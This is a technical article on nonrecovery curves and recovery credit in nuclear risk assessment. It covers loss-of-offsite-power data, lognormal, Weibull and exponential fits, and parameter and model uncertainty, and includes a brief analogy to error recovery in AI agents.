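# Nonrecovery curves and repair transitions in time-dependent risk models

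## Failure, recovery and the time available

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how likely a complex system is to cause harm. Analysts list the sequences of failures that lead to the harm, estimate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities. In many of these sequences, people or automatic equipment may restore what failed before the harm follows, so the estimate depends on how likely they are to do so in time. Nuclear risk analysts take that probability from a nonrecovery curve, which gives the probability that a lost function is still missing at time t. Engineers who model a system as a set of states instead use a recovery transition, which is a move from a failed state back to a working one, with a specified rate or distribution of times. For a single component, the nonrecovery curve and the recovery transition determine each other.

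Suppose a nuclear plant loses power from the grid, which analysts call a loss of offsite power (LOOP). The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps producing heat through radioactive decay, and most of the pumps that remove the heat need electricity. The plant's diesel generators start and supply it, but some hours later the last working generator fails. The plant has now lost both grid power and its own emergency supply of alternating current, a condition called station blackout. If cooling stops and is not restored, the water around the fuel boils away until the core is uncovered and overheats. The time available to restore power ends at that point.

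In *Impact of Uncertainty on Calculations for Recovery from Loss of Offsite Power*, Kelly (2010) assumes that the water level drops below the top of the core 1.5 hours after the generator fails, and that operators need 12 minutes to reconnect the safety equipment once the grid is live again. The grid therefore has to come back within 1.3 hours of the generator failure (Kelly gives 1.32). This is the available time, the time from a failure until recovery can no longer prevent the harm.

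The time available for recovery depends partly on when the failure happens. Decay heat falls over the hours after shutdown, so operators have longer to recover from a generator failure that happens late than from one that happens early. Kelly mentions this complication but sets it aside, though the effect can be large. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote for its own analysts, gives an example from a common reactor design. If a steam-driven feedwater pump runs for the first two hours of a blackout before failing, the time until the core is uncovered can double.

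### Event trees and fault trees

A PRA starts with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe or a loss of grid power, and an estimate of how often that event occurs. Analysts then work out which further failures would turn it into an accident. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, they add the probabilities of all the sequences that lead to the same outcome and multiply the sum by the frequency of the initiating event.

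An event tree lays these sequences out. It begins with the initiating event and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. In NRC's glossary entry *Event tree*, every path ends in either safe recovery or core damage. NRC's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2005 study of the 103 power reactors then operating in the United States, gives a fuller example. In its tree for a loss of grid power, the first branch is whether the control rods drop and shut the reactor down, and the next is whether the emergency generators start and power the safety equipment. If the generators do not, the path continues in a second tree, for blackouts. Its branches cover the feedwater pump that needs no alternating current, a relief valve that may stick open, and the seals of the main coolant pumps, which may leak. The recovery branches come after these.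 One is for the return of grid power within a set time, between one and seven hours depending on what has already gone wrong, and the last is for the recovery of a failed generator.

Most paths through these trees end without core damage. Using data through 2004, the NRC estimated 0.036 losses of grid power per year of reactor operation, and about three cases of core damage through blackout per million such years. By these estimates, roughly one loss of grid power in 12,000 leads to core damage through blackout.

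Fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches. A fault tree has one system failure at the top, for instance "no emergency power", and the failures of single components at the bottom. *Fault Tree Analysis* (Ruijters and Stoelinga, 2014) describes the gates between them as the ways in which failures propagate. An AND gate fails when all its inputs have failed, an OR gate when any of them has, and a voting gate when at least a stated number have. If a plant needs only one of its two generators, and each fails independently with probability 0.05, an AND gate gives a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 that both fail.

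A tree of this kind cannot represent the order of events. Ruijters and Stoelinga illustrate the problem with a switch that transfers a system from a component to its spare. If the switch breaks first, the system goes down when the component later fails, but if the switch breaks after bringing in the spare, the system keeps running. Both cases involve the same two failures, so an ordinary fault tree cannot distinguish them.

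A dynamic fault tree can account for when parts fail as well as which parts fail, because it has extra gates for order, spares and dependence. A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in a given order. A spare gate brings in replacements one after another, and these can have a lower failure rate while they wait, as a spare tyre wears more slowly than one on the road. A functional dependency gate makes the failure of one part, such as a power supply, cause other parts to fail.

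Adding repair to a dynamic fault tree can make its gates ambiguous. If a crew repairs the second input of a priority-AND gate and that input then fails again, the usual informal description of the gate does not settle whether the gate itself has failed. Builders of repairable dynamic fault trees have to write their own rules for such cases, and some also add a repair box, which sets which failed component the crew works on next.

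### The nonrecovery curve

Recovery time varies from one occasion to the next, so analysts treat it as a random variable T. Its distribution function F(t) is the probability that recovery has happened by time t, and 1 − F(t) is the nonrecovery probability. The nonrecovery probability starts at 1 and falls as t grows, and its value at the available time is the chance that recovery comes too late. If it is 0.2 at 1.3 hours, one in five blackouts of the kind Kelly describes ends with the core uncovered.

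The recovery rate is the chance per unit of time that a failure still unrecovered ends now. With f(t) for the probability density of the recovery time, it is

r(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

The denominator matters. The rate concerns only those failures that have lasted until t, and not all the failures that ever began.

Suppose the rate is a constant, λ. In a short interval Δt, a share λΔt of the outages still in progress comes to an end, so that

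1 − F(t + Δt) = (1 − F(t)) × (1 − λΔt).

The curve loses the same fraction of its height in every interval of the same length. As the intervals shrink, the only curve with that property and a starting value of 1 is the exponential:

1 − F(t) = e^(−λt).

At a recovery rate of 1 per hour, 37% of outages last longer than an hour, 14% longer than two and 5% longer than three. An exponential curve is memoryless, so an outage that has lasted ten hours has the same 63% chance of ending within the next hour as one that has just begun.

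On the overall curve for losses of grid power in NRC's 2005 study, 53% of outages last longer than one hour and 32% longer than two, so 60% of the outages still in progress after one hour last at least another hour. At eight hours, 6.7% of outages are still in progress, and at nine hours 5.8% are, so 86% of those that reach eight hours last at least another hour. The recovery rate has fallen, which means that the longer an outage has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) fits lognormal curves to more recent US outages, and their recovery rates also fall after an early peak.

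The average recovery rate can fall over time even if no repair slows down, because easy failures tend to be fixed first. For example, if half of all failures are easy, with a constant recovery rate of 2 per hour, and half are hard, with a constant rate of 0.2 per hour, the average rate starts at 1.1 per hour. After two hours, nearly all the easy failures have been fixed, about 97% of the remaining failures are hard, and the average rate has dropped to about 0.25 per hour. The 2005 curve is partly a mixture of this sort, since it averages separate curves for outages that began in the plant, in its switchyard, on the wider grid and in bad weather.

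In the extreme case, some failures have a recovery rate of zero. The never-recovered fraction is the share of failures that would remain however long one waited. It makes the nonrecovery curve level off above zero, after which more available time does not lower the probability of nonrecovery.

Assuming the wrong shape for the curve can lead to large errors. An analyst who knew only the first hour of the 2005 curve and assumed a constant recovery rate afterward would calculate the nonrecovery probability at eight hours as 0.53⁸, or about 0.006. The curve gives 0.067, more than ten times as high. Early recoveries are the most common, but they are a poor guide to the late part of the curve, where small nonrecovery probabilities come from.

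### Recovery and repair

PRA distinguishes recovery from repair. Recovery restores a lost function, possibly by another means. Repair corrects the cause of the failure and returns the failed part to service. If the motor on a valve burns out, an operator who opens the valve with a hand wheel has recovered the function, and a technician who replaces the motor has repaired the valve. NRC's other examples of recovery include opening doors to cool a room after the ventilation fails and starting a system by hand when the automatic signal does not come. Its examples of repair include fixing a pump that would not start and replacing a failed circuit breaker.

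The return of grid power can be either recovery or repair. NRC counts it as recovery when grid operators route power around a fault in the grid, and as repair when crews fix storm damage. A nonrecovery curve for all kinds of outages therefore mixes the two. The word "nonrecovery" does not distinguish them either, because the handbook uses it for the failure of any human action, including repair, to restore a part or a function.

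Estimates of recovery and repair rest on different evidence. Operators usually recover a function by following a written procedure, and analysts can estimate how often they would fail with human reliability analysis, a family of methods for estimating the probability of human error. Repair depends on what broke and why, which nobody knows in advance, so for a general model NRC normally wants records of past repairs. Grid power is a partial exception because much of the work of restoring it is outside the plant staff's control, so analysts rely on records there too. For both repairs and grid power, the records must include the times of failure and recovery, because analysts need to know whether recovery came soon enough, and a count of successes doesn't show that.

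Recovery and repair also leave the system in different conditions. After an operator cranks the valve open by hand, the motor still doesn't work, so someone will have to go back and use the hand wheel to close the valve. A model with a single "working" state for both outcomes would overstate how well the plant could handle the next failure.

### What recovery credit does to an estimate

Recovery credit is the reduction in estimated risk that an analyst takes because a failure may be recovered or repaired in time. It enters as a multiplication. If a sequence would damage the core once in 10,000 years with no chance of recovery, and the nonrecovery probability at the available time is 0.01, then

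10⁻⁴ per year × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per year.

The estimated risk of that sequence has fallen a hundredfold. An owner could get the same reduction by paying to build a backup system that fails one time in a hundred, but the credit requires only a defensible number.

An error in the nonrecovery probability changes the estimated probability of the sequence by the same factor. If the estimate is 0.01 and the true value is 0.05, the sequence is five times as likely as estimated. A small nonrecovery probability is also hard to check directly. At 0.01, only about one outage in a hundred outlasts the time available, so a record of fifty outages may not include one.

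The credit applies only where recovery is possible. If 5% of the risk comes from sequences that nobody could recover, a hundredfold credit on the other 95% lowers the total by a factor of about 17, and even a perfect recovery procedure could not lower it by more than a factor of 20. An analyst also cannot simply multiply two credits. Two recovery attempts with nonrecovery probabilities of 0.1 each give 0.01 only if the failure of the first does not make the second more likely to fail. NRC points out that it usually does, because the first attempt has used up time and people.

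The traditional calculation multiplies the probability that the generator fails by the probability that the grid stays down too long, ignoring when the generator fails. Kelly describes a more accurate method, convolution, which integrates over the possible times of the generator's failure and often gives a lower risk estimate.

### AI agents

The same quantities can describe an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools. At each step of a task, the model writes an action, such as a command or a request to an online service. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as input for the next step. Any step can be an error, such as deleting the wrong folder, and there are three ways to recover. In self-recovery, which researchers have measured on some kinds of task, the agent corrects its own error during the task without help. Rollback returns the agent,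 its workspace or an outside system to an earlier saved state. In human intervention, a person notices the error and stops or corrects the agent. The available time may be measured in steps instead of hours, and for some actions it is close to zero. Once a payment has gone through, restoring the agent's files does not return the money, and the only remedy left is a compensating action, a new action that offsets the effect, such as a refund.

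## National nonrecovery curves for loss of offsite power

The United States has had enough losses of offsite power for analysts to draw nonrecovery curves from experience. Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, records these events for the NRC and regularly updates the curves. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) lists 189 losses between 1987 and 2023, counting each affected reactor separately. It excludes cases in which a running reactor stayed on line or only part of a unit's safety equipment lost grid power. Analysts can use the curves in both the NRC's and the industry's models of individual plants.

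Work on such curves goes back to the 1980s. In *Modeling Time to Recovery and Initiating Event Frequency*, Iman and Hora (1988) sorted 63 incidents by cause into plant faults, grid faults and severe weather. They fitted exponential, lognormal, gamma and Weibull distributions to the recovery times and used Bayesian methods to compare the fits. They then combined the three causes' curves into one, with weights that an analyst could change for a plant with stormier weather, for example. The NRC's *Loss Of Offsite Power* page describes two other studies. NUREG-1032, which the NRC published in 1988, evaluated the risk from events through 1985, and NUREG/CR-5496 re-estimated loss frequency and recovery time using events from 1980 to 1996.

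The NRC study of 2005, most of whose authors worked at the Idaho laboratory, set the pattern that the updates still follow. It has four causes, because it separates the switchyard from the plant, and it uses a lognormal curve for each. (Kelly later tested that choice of distribution on grid outages.)

### Four causes

The switchyard is the area of high-voltage equipment where the transmission lines meet the plant. A fault is plant-centered if it lies on the plant side of the high-voltage terminals of the plant's transformers, switchyard-centered if it lies between those terminals and the point where the lines leave the yard, and grid-related if it lies beyond that point. The classification also depends on who can restore the power. An outage is usually switchyard-centered if a line fails inside the yard and plant staff can reconnect it. It is grid-related if the line fails because the grid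 is overloaded or its voltage is unstable, since the transmission operator then has to act.

The fourth category, weather, covers widespread storms that can cause major disruption, such as hurricanes, tornadoes and ice storms. Lightning is classified under the plant or switchyard category because it normally strikes one spot.

In practice, similar outages can end up in different categories. Since 2009, outages caused by lightning have been classified under switchyard (La Salle), grid (Oyster Creek) and weather (Wolf Creek). When a storm cut off the Pilgrim plant in February 2013, the outage was classified under weather, but when ice cut it off again two days later, for about 40 hours, the outage was classified under switchyard. One fault can also add outages to two curves. In April 2012, the second reactor at Catawba was down for refueling and was drawing its grid power through the first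 reactor's connection, as Johnson and Ma (2019) explain in *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 1987–2018*. A plant fault at the first reactor therefore cut off both, and was recorded as one plant outage and one switchyard outage. Each curve is based on between 16 and 32 outages, so a few such decisions can visibly change it.

### Power that could have been restored

For each outage, the laboratory records three points in time. The first is when grid power returned to the switchyard. The "potential" recovery time is when operators could have brought that power to a safety bus, the conductor that feeds the plant's safety equipment. The "actual" restoration time is when they did.

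The curves use potential recovery times rather than actual ones. In most outages the diesel generators work, so operators have no need to hurry to reconnect to a grid that has just failed. In a station blackout, they would reconnect as soon as they could. Using actual times would therefore overstate how long recovery would take in a blackout.

The drawback of potential recovery times is that someone has to judge what operators could have done. For all nine reactors that lost power in the northeastern blackout of August 2003, the potential time is exactly five minutes after power returned to the switchyard, which looks like a standard allowance for switching rather than nine separate estimates. Potential and actual times can also differ greatly. After tornadoes cut off the Browns Ferry plant in April 2011, operators took 7,414 minutes, or just over five days, to restore grid power to the safety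 buses. In the 2023 update, Johnson and Ma list the potential time as 16 minutes and mark it as an estimate.

That estimate has changed since the 2018 update, in which Johnson and Ma gave 7,414 minutes as the potential time too. The estimate for a snowstorm outage at Pilgrim in January 2015 fell from 3,641 minutes to 2 between the 2018 and 2023 updates. There may be good reasons for both revisions (at Browns Ferry, one 161-kilovolt line remained available to the third reactor throughout). With everything else as in the 2023 update, the two revisions together lower the probability that a weather outage lasts more than eight hours from 0.61 to the published 0.45.

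An outage that hits several reactors at one site counts once, with the longest recovery time. When Calvert Cliffs lost grid power in April 2015, the potential recovery times were 210 minutes for one reactor and 29 for the other, so the curve uses 210. Johnson and Ma reason that reactors cut off on the same day at the same site do not recover independently. If each of the three reactors at Browns Ferry counted separately, one set of tornadoes would be counted as three independent pieces of evidence about how long storm-related outages last.

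However, the rule applies only within a site. The 2003 blackout hit seven sites, and each site's recovery time is counted separately, so one blackout accounts for seven of the 17 grid outages behind the national curve. The seven times range from 54 minutes at Ginna to almost 11 hours at Davis-Besse. They provide some information about how recovery varies from place to place, but much less about how it varies from one blackout to the next.

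### The lognormal fit

A recovery time has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the normal, bell-shaped distribution. To fit one, Johnson and Ma take the natural logarithm of every recovery time in a category, in hours. The average of the logarithms is μ, and their standard deviation is σ. These two numbers fix the whole curve:

1 − F(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The median recovery time is e^μ, and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2).

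| Cause | Outages | μ | σ | Median (hours) | Mean (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 16 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 1.69 | 18.61 |
| Switchyard | 32 | 0.33 | 1.69 | 1.39 | 5.78 |
| Grid | 17 | 0.35 | 1.36 | 1.42 | 3.57 |
| Weather | 20 | 1.83 | 1.99 | 6.20 | 44.49 |

For a grid outage at eight hours, ln 8 is 2.08. Subtracting μ leaves 1.73, and dividing by σ gives 1.27. A standard normal variable is below 1.27 with probability 0.898, so the nonrecovery probability is about 0.102, which agrees with the published 0.101 to within rounding.

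The next table gives the published nonrecovery probabilities at four times. The last column, calculated from two of the others, gives the probability that an outage that has already lasted four hours will last at least four more.

| Cause | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | 24 hours | 4 more hours after the first 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0.595 | 0.347 | 0.239 | 0.113 | 0.69 |
| Switchyard | 0.576 | 0.265 | 0.150 | 0.046 | 0.57 |
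| Grid | 0.601 | 0.223 | 0.101 | 0.019 | 0.45 |
| Weather | 0.821 | 0.587 | 0.449 | 0.248 | 0.76 |

At one hour, the curves for plant, switchyard and grid outages are almost the same, but at 24 hours a plant outage is six times as likely as a grid outage to still be in progress. The medians of these three causes are close together, so nearly all of the difference comes from σ, the spread of the logarithms of the recovery times. Mixing up these causes would therefore produce little error if the time available for recovery were half an hour or an hour, but a large error if it were a day.

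The conditional probabilities depend on the same spread. A new grid outage has a 0.223 chance of lasting at least four hours. If it does, the chance that it lasts at least four more is 0.101/0.223, or 0.45, about twice as high. An analyst who models a generator that runs for four hours and then fails has to use the 0.45.

### Which years to count

For most of the 2023 update, Johnson and Ma use the latest 15 years of data, from 2009 on, so that the results describe the industry as it is now. For the recovery curves, they use data from 1997 on, because the recovery times since 1997 fit a lognormal distribution and those since 2009 did not. Earlier reports in the series also treated 1997 as the start of deregulation in the US electricity industry.

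The data were chosen to suit the lognormal distribution, whereas an analyst would usually choose the data that best represent the present and then look for a distribution that fits them. Iman and Hora had three other distributions to try, and an analyst could also read probabilities directly off the recorded times. The longer period does provide more data. The years since 2009 contain only 36 separate outages, or nine per cause on average, and the years since 1997 contain 85. Nine recovery times would leave any curve very uncertain. But a curve that fits the longer period may not describe recent outages, and the recent data's failure to fit is a reason to doubt that it does.

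The choice of years affected the plant curve most. The mean recovery time for plant outages was 4.53 hours in the 2018 update, which used data from 1988 on, and 18.61 hours in the 2023 update. Few plant outages occurred between the updates, and the mean rose mainly because the 2023 update excluded data from before 1997. Of the 33 plant outages in the older fit, 19 dated from before that year, and all 19 lasted less than five hours. Without them, the few long outages make up a larger share of the data.

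One of the 16 outages in the current plant curve accounts for 144 of their 218 total hours. In March 2013, the first reactor at the Arkansas plant lost grid power while it was already shut down, and the power did not return for six days. Without this outage, the fitted mean falls from 18.6 hours to 7.7. The 2018 data also included it, but with 32 shorter outages instead of 15.

The median rose much less than the mean, from 0.90 hours to 1.69, because it depends only on μ. The rise in μ multiplied both the median and the mean by about 1.9. The mean also depends on σ², and the rise in σ from 1.80 to 2.19 multiplied it by a further 2.2.

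A risk model uses the nonrecovery probability at a given time, not the median or the mean. For plant outages, the probability at eight hours rose from about 0.11 in the 2018 fit to 0.24 in the 2023 fit. The estimated risk of a sequence that depended on recovering from such an outage within eight hours would have roughly doubled, mainly because the laboratory stopped using data from before 1997.

### How much one outage can move the curve

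The fit uses the logarithms of recovery times, so a very short outage can affect it as much as a very long one. Pilgrim lost offsite power after a grid fault in October 2013. The 2023 update gives a potential recovery time of two minutes for this event, about one forty-third of the median for grid outages. On a logarithmic scale, that is as far from the median as an outage of 60 hours. Including it widens the fitted spread of recovery times, and since the lognormal curve is symmetrical in the logarithm, a wider spread also raises the estimated probability of very long outages.

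Johnson and Ma list every recovery time, so the effect is easy to check. The 17 grid times reproduce their μ and σ exactly. Leaving out the two-minute outage lowers the fitted probability that a grid outage lasts more than eight hours from 0.10 to 0.065, and the probability that it lasts more than 24 hours from 0.019 to 0.004. Including that one short outage therefore makes day-long outages look more than four times as likely, an increase that comes from the fitting method and is not evidence about the grid.

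The weather curve has a similar problem. Three of its 20 outages have potential times of 16 minutes or less, and these pull the fitted median down to 6.2 hours, compared with 13 hours for the recorded times. The fitted mean errs in the other direction, at 44 hours compared with a recorded average of 17. Twelve of the 20 outages (0.60) lasted longer than eight hours, but the curve gives a probability of 0.45. Twenty outages are too few to rule out chance as the reason for this gap. Still, for an analyst who needs a number for a storm and has about eight hours available, the published curve understates the observed share of outages that last that long.

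Johnson and Ma publish standard errors for μ and σ so that analysts can carry the uncertainty into their models. For the nonrecovery probability of a grid outage at eight hours, these errors imply a 95% range of roughly 0.03 to 0.26 around the central estimate of 0.10. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 17 outages as independent, although seven came from the same blackout, and assumes that the lognormal shape and the potential times are correct.

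### Fewer losses, longer outages

Recovery times appear to be getting longer. Johnson and Ma fit a trend line to the logarithms of the 85 recovery times since 1997 and find an increase, with a p-value of 0.018. (The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if recovery times had not really changed.) Their line puts a typical outage at about one hour in 1997 and about five and a half hours in 2021, the year of the last outage in the data. If the trend is real, a curve that weights every year since 1997 equally underestimates how long outages last today.

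Among the four causes, only switchyard outages show the trend clearly (p = 0.016). The trend is strongest for outages at reactors that were already shut down (p = 0.003), and for reactors that were running it is weak enough that it could be chance (p = 0.375). The curves combine both kinds of outage, as the 2005 study did. But risk analysts are most concerned about blackouts that start at a running reactor, where there is more decay heat to remove. For that purpose, including outages at shut-down reactors, such as the six-day outage at Arkansas, may make the curves too pessimistic.

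The evidence for a trend has also weakened with revision. In the 2018 update, Johnson and Ma found a much stronger increase for all outages (p = 0.00001) and an increase for grid outages (p = 0.012). The grid trend disappeared in the 2023 update. No new grid outages had entered the record, so the trend disappeared because the laboratory had changed how it treated old ones. For example, the laboratory had previously counted the two-minute outage at Pilgrim as 23 hours.

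The 2023 curves can be compared more simply with the overall curve in the NRC's 2005 study, without the trend line. An analyst who wants one curve for all causes can weight each curve by how often its cause occurs, as Iman and Hora did. Between 2009 and 2023, running reactors had 6 plant, 9 switchyard, 7 grid and 10 weather outages. With these weights, the 2023 curves give a nonrecovery probability of 0.25 at eight hours. The 2005 curve gave 0.067.

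Losses of grid power have become rarer over the same period, from 0.036 per year of reactor operation in the 2005 study to 0.024. There were none in 2022 or 2023, though NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 24, 2024* (2024) describes one at a two-unit plant, where one reactor shut down from full power and the other kept running. The drop in frequency does not make up for the longer outages. Multiplying frequency by nonrecovery probability gives about one outage of more than eight hours per 400 years of reactor operation in the 2005 study and about one per 170 years now.

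Some of this increase could come from the fitting choices, but the outage record also suggests an increase. Of the 32 outages at running reactors since 2009, nine lasted more than eight hours, a share of 0.28. That share is uncertain because the nine come from only seven separate events, and two of them, at La Salle, passed eight hours by one minute. Even so, nine would be very unlikely if the true probability were still 0.067, since the expected number would be about two.

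At one hour the change is much smaller, from 0.53 on the 2005 curve to 0.66 on the weighted curves. Replacing the 2005 curve with the current ones would therefore make little difference to sequences where the core is uncovered within an hour or so. The estimates would rise most for sequences with many hours available, where the 2005 curve allowed the most recovery credit.

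## Fourteen grid recovery times and three fitted curves

The national curves depend on both the outage record and the choice of a lognormal distribution. Kelly examined how much such a choice matters, using 14 recovery times from grid outages in one region of the United States. Ten of the outages ended within an hour, after 0.1, 0.133, 0.183, 0.25, 0.3, 0.333 (twice), 0.55, 0.667 and 0.917 hours. Three more lasted 1.5, 1.517 and 2.083 hours. The longest lasted 6.467 hours, 42% of the total for all 14.

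Kelly asked how likely a grid outage is to last more than eight hours. Analysts use such probabilities when the NRC judges how serious a plant inspection finding is. None of the 14 outages lasted eight hours, so estimating this probability requires extending a fitted curve beyond the longest observed outage.

### Three curves through the same data

The exponential distribution assumes a constant recovery rate, λ. The best estimate of λ (the maximum likelihood estimate, which makes the recorded times most probable) is the number of recoveries divided by the total hours of outage:

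λ = 14 / 15.33 = 0.913 per hour.

The nonrecovery probability at eight hours is then

e^(−0.913 × 8) = e^(−7.30) = 0.00067,

or about one outage in 1,500.

The Weibull distribution has a second parameter, β, which lets the recovery rate change over time:

1 − F(t) = e^(−λt^β), with recovery rate r(t) = λβt^(β−1).

If β is 1, this curve is the exponential. The recovery rate falls steadily if β is below 1 and rises if β is above 1. The best fit to the 14 recovery times has a β of about 0.84, so the rate falls slowly. Kelly's estimate for eight hours is 0.0028, four times the exponential estimate.

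Under the lognormal distribution, which is also used for the national curves, the recovery rate rises to a peak and then declines permanently. For these data, μ is −0.61 and σ is 1.13. The logarithm of eight hours, 2.08, is therefore about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and Kelly's estimate of the probability of nonrecovery by then is 0.0088.

The table compares the three best fits with the recorded outages. The values at eight hours are Kelly's, and the others follow from the same fits.

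| Hours | Recorded outages lasting longer | Exponential | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 of 14 (0.50) | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 4 of 14 (0.29) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 2 of 14 (0.14) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1 of 14 (0.07) | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| 8 | none | 0.00067 | 0.0028 | 0.0088 |
| 24 | none | 0.0000000003 | 0.0000004 | 0.0004 |

At two hours the highest estimate is about a third above the lowest. At eight hours it is 13 times the lowest, and at 24 hours more than a million times. The curves separate because they imply different recovery rates for an outage that has already lasted a long time. At eight hours, the rate is 0.91 per hour on the exponential curve, about 0.6 on the Weibull and about 0.3 on the lognormal. Only one recorded outage lasted longer than 2.1 hours, so the data provide very little information about which rate is right.

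### Averaging over uncertain parameters

The estimates so far treat the fitted parameters as known, but 14 observations leave them uncertain. Kelly calls this uncertainty epistemic and distinguishes it from the variation in length from one outage to the next, which is called aleatory. Kelly accounts for the epistemic uncertainty with Bayesian inference. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes what is known about a parameter before seeing the data, and updates it with the data to get a posterior distribution. Kelly chose priors that carry very little information, so the 14 times determine the result almost entirely.

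For the exponential model, λ has a 90% posterior probability of lying between 0.55 and 1.35 per hour. The nonrecovery probability at eight hours is 0.012 at the low end of that range and 0.00002 at the high end. If these two rates were equally likely, the nonrecovery probability would be the average of the two values, 0.006, compared with only 0.0005 at the midpoint rate of 0.95. Averaging over an uncertain rate raises the nonrecovery probability because a slower rate than expected can add much more to a small probability than a faster one can remove.

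Kelly computed the full average by simulation, but for the exponential model it also has an exact formula. With Kelly's prior, the posterior density of λ is proportional to λ^13 × e^(−15.33λ). Averaging e^(−8λ) over that density gives

(15.33 / (15.33 + 8))^14 = 0.657^14 = 0.0028,

which is about four times the point estimate. The same formula for one hour gives 0.41, compared with a point estimate of 0.40. Parameter uncertainty barely changes the result in the range where most of the outages lie.

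| Model | Point estimate at 8 hours | Average over parameters | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.00067 | 0.0028 | 0.00002 to 0.012 |
| Weibull | 0.0028 | 0.012 | 0.00006 to 0.052 |
| Lognormal | 0.0088 | 0.023 | 0.0009 to 0.078 |

For the Weibull model, most of the increase comes from uncertainty about β, whose 90% interval runs from 0.58 to 1.11, so the data don't show whether the recovery rate falls, stays constant or rises. Kelly also attributes part of the increase to a negative correlation between β and λ, but that correlation should make the increase smaller. When β is low, λ tends to be high, and their effects partly cancel in the term λt^β.

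The highest average in the table is 34 times the lowest point estimate, although every figure comes from the same 14 outages. Kelly concludes, more cautiously, that a point estimate of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of 10. Kelly says analysts had largely ignored parameter uncertainty. Ignoring it makes the estimated risk too low in all three models.

### Choosing among the curves

Kelly then used several checks to see which distribution fits best, starting with a plot of the cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard is the recovery rate added up from the start of an outage to time t, and it equals −ln(1 − F(t)). A constant rate would give a straight line, but Kelly's plot bends, which suggests that the exponential model may be inadequate.

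Most of the bend comes from a single outage. To estimate the cumulative hazard, an analyst adds 1/n at each recovery, where n is the number of outages still in progress just before it. The slope of the resulting plot is about 1.3 per hour over the first ten recoveries, 0.9 over the next three, and 0.2 between the thirteenth and the last, at 6.467 hours. Without that last point, the line would be fairly straight.

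The other checks give a number for each model. For BIC and DIC, which are explained below, lower is better.

| Check | Exponential | Weibull | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5th percentile of simulated times (hours) | 4.7 | about 6 | about 7.5 |
| Bayesian p-value (ideally near 0.5) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| BIC | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| DIC | 32.6 | 33.7 | 30.2 |

The first row comes from recovery times that Kelly simulated with each fitted model. The longest recorded outage, 6.467 hours, is above the 97.5th percentile for the exponential and Weibull models but below it for the lognormal. Kelly concludes that only the lognormal can reproduce the data with reasonable probability.

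That test is too strict because it compares the longest of 14 outages with a limit meant for one. Even if a model is exactly right, there is a 30% chance that at least one of 14 outages exceeds the model's 97.5th percentile. A fairer test is the probability that the longest of 14 outages lasts at least 6.467 hours. With the best-fitting parameters, this is about 4% for the exponential, 10% for the Weibull and 18% for the lognormal. The order is the same as Kelly's, but the case against the Weibull is weak.

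The Bayesian p-value measures how well the simulated times, taken as a whole, match the recorded ones. Kelly considers all three models reasonable by this measure, and the Weibull's value is slightly closer to the ideal than the others.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter, since a model with more parameters can fit the data more closely. The deviance information criterion (DIC) is a similar score, which Kelly's software calculates automatically. Both slightly favor the lognormal. The BIC gap between the lognormal and the exponential is 0.9, or odds of only about three to two. On DIC, the lognormal leads the other two models by 2.4 and 3.6. According to the guide *DIC FAQ*, reporting only the model with the lowest DIC could be misleading when the gap is below about 5 and the models lead to very different conclusions,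 both of which are true here.

An earlier analysis by Iman and Hora also favored the lognormal for grid outages, but it provides little additional support. They compared four distributions on 13 grid recovery times, starting with equal probability for each. The resulting probabilities were 0.53 for the lognormal, 0.18 for the exponential, 0.18 for the gamma (which, like the Weibull, allows a rising or falling rate) and 0.11 for the Weibull. Eleven of the 13 times match Kelly's after rounding, including the longest, so the two analyses probably used mostly the same outages. Iman and Hora also wrote that any of the four distributions would work almost as well as the others.

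The result was much clearer for the 43 plant-centered outages in the same data, where the Weibull and gamma together had a probability of 0.96, the lognormal 0.04 and the exponential 0.0004. A larger record can therefore rule out some distributions, and this one nearly ruled out the lognormal. The preference for a lognormal on 14 grid outages is a poor reason to assume one for other kinds of failure.

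### Averaging the models

An analyst who cannot tell which model is right can average over them, giving each a weight that reflects how well the data support it. A full calculation needs more informative priors than Kelly had used and some difficult integrals, so Kelly approximated the weights from the BIC scores:

weight of model i = e^(−Δᵢ/2) / (sum of e^(−Δ/2) over all the models),

where Δ is the difference between a model's BIC and the lowest BIC. The approximation assumes that the three models were equally likely before the data came in. Kelly's scores give weights of 0.557 for the lognormal, 0.355 for the exponential and 0.088 for the Weibull. The averaged nonrecovery probability at eight hours is then

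0.557 × 0.023 + 0.355 × 0.0028 + 0.088 × 0.012 = 0.015.

Kelly gives a 90% interval of 0.000067 to 0.06, so the upper end is about 900 times the lower. The lognormal model contributes about 85% of the average because it has the largest weight and the highest nonrecovery probability.

The equal starting weights are open to question because the larger outage records, which go beyond these 14 outages, show that recovery rates fall over time, while the exponential model assumes a constant rate. An analyst who dropped that model for this reason would get about 0.021. Averaging also covers only the models included. None of Kelly's three has a never-recovered fraction, for example, so the average cannot reflect the possibility that some outages last indefinitely.

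### The middle of the curve and the tail

The eight-hour estimates depend heavily on the longest outage. Without it, the exponential estimate falls from 0.00067 to 0.000008, a factor of more than 80, and the lognormal estimate falls from 0.0088 to 0.001. At half an hour, the lognormal estimate falls only from 0.53 to 0.46, because half of the outages ended before that time and half after it, so no single outage has much effect.

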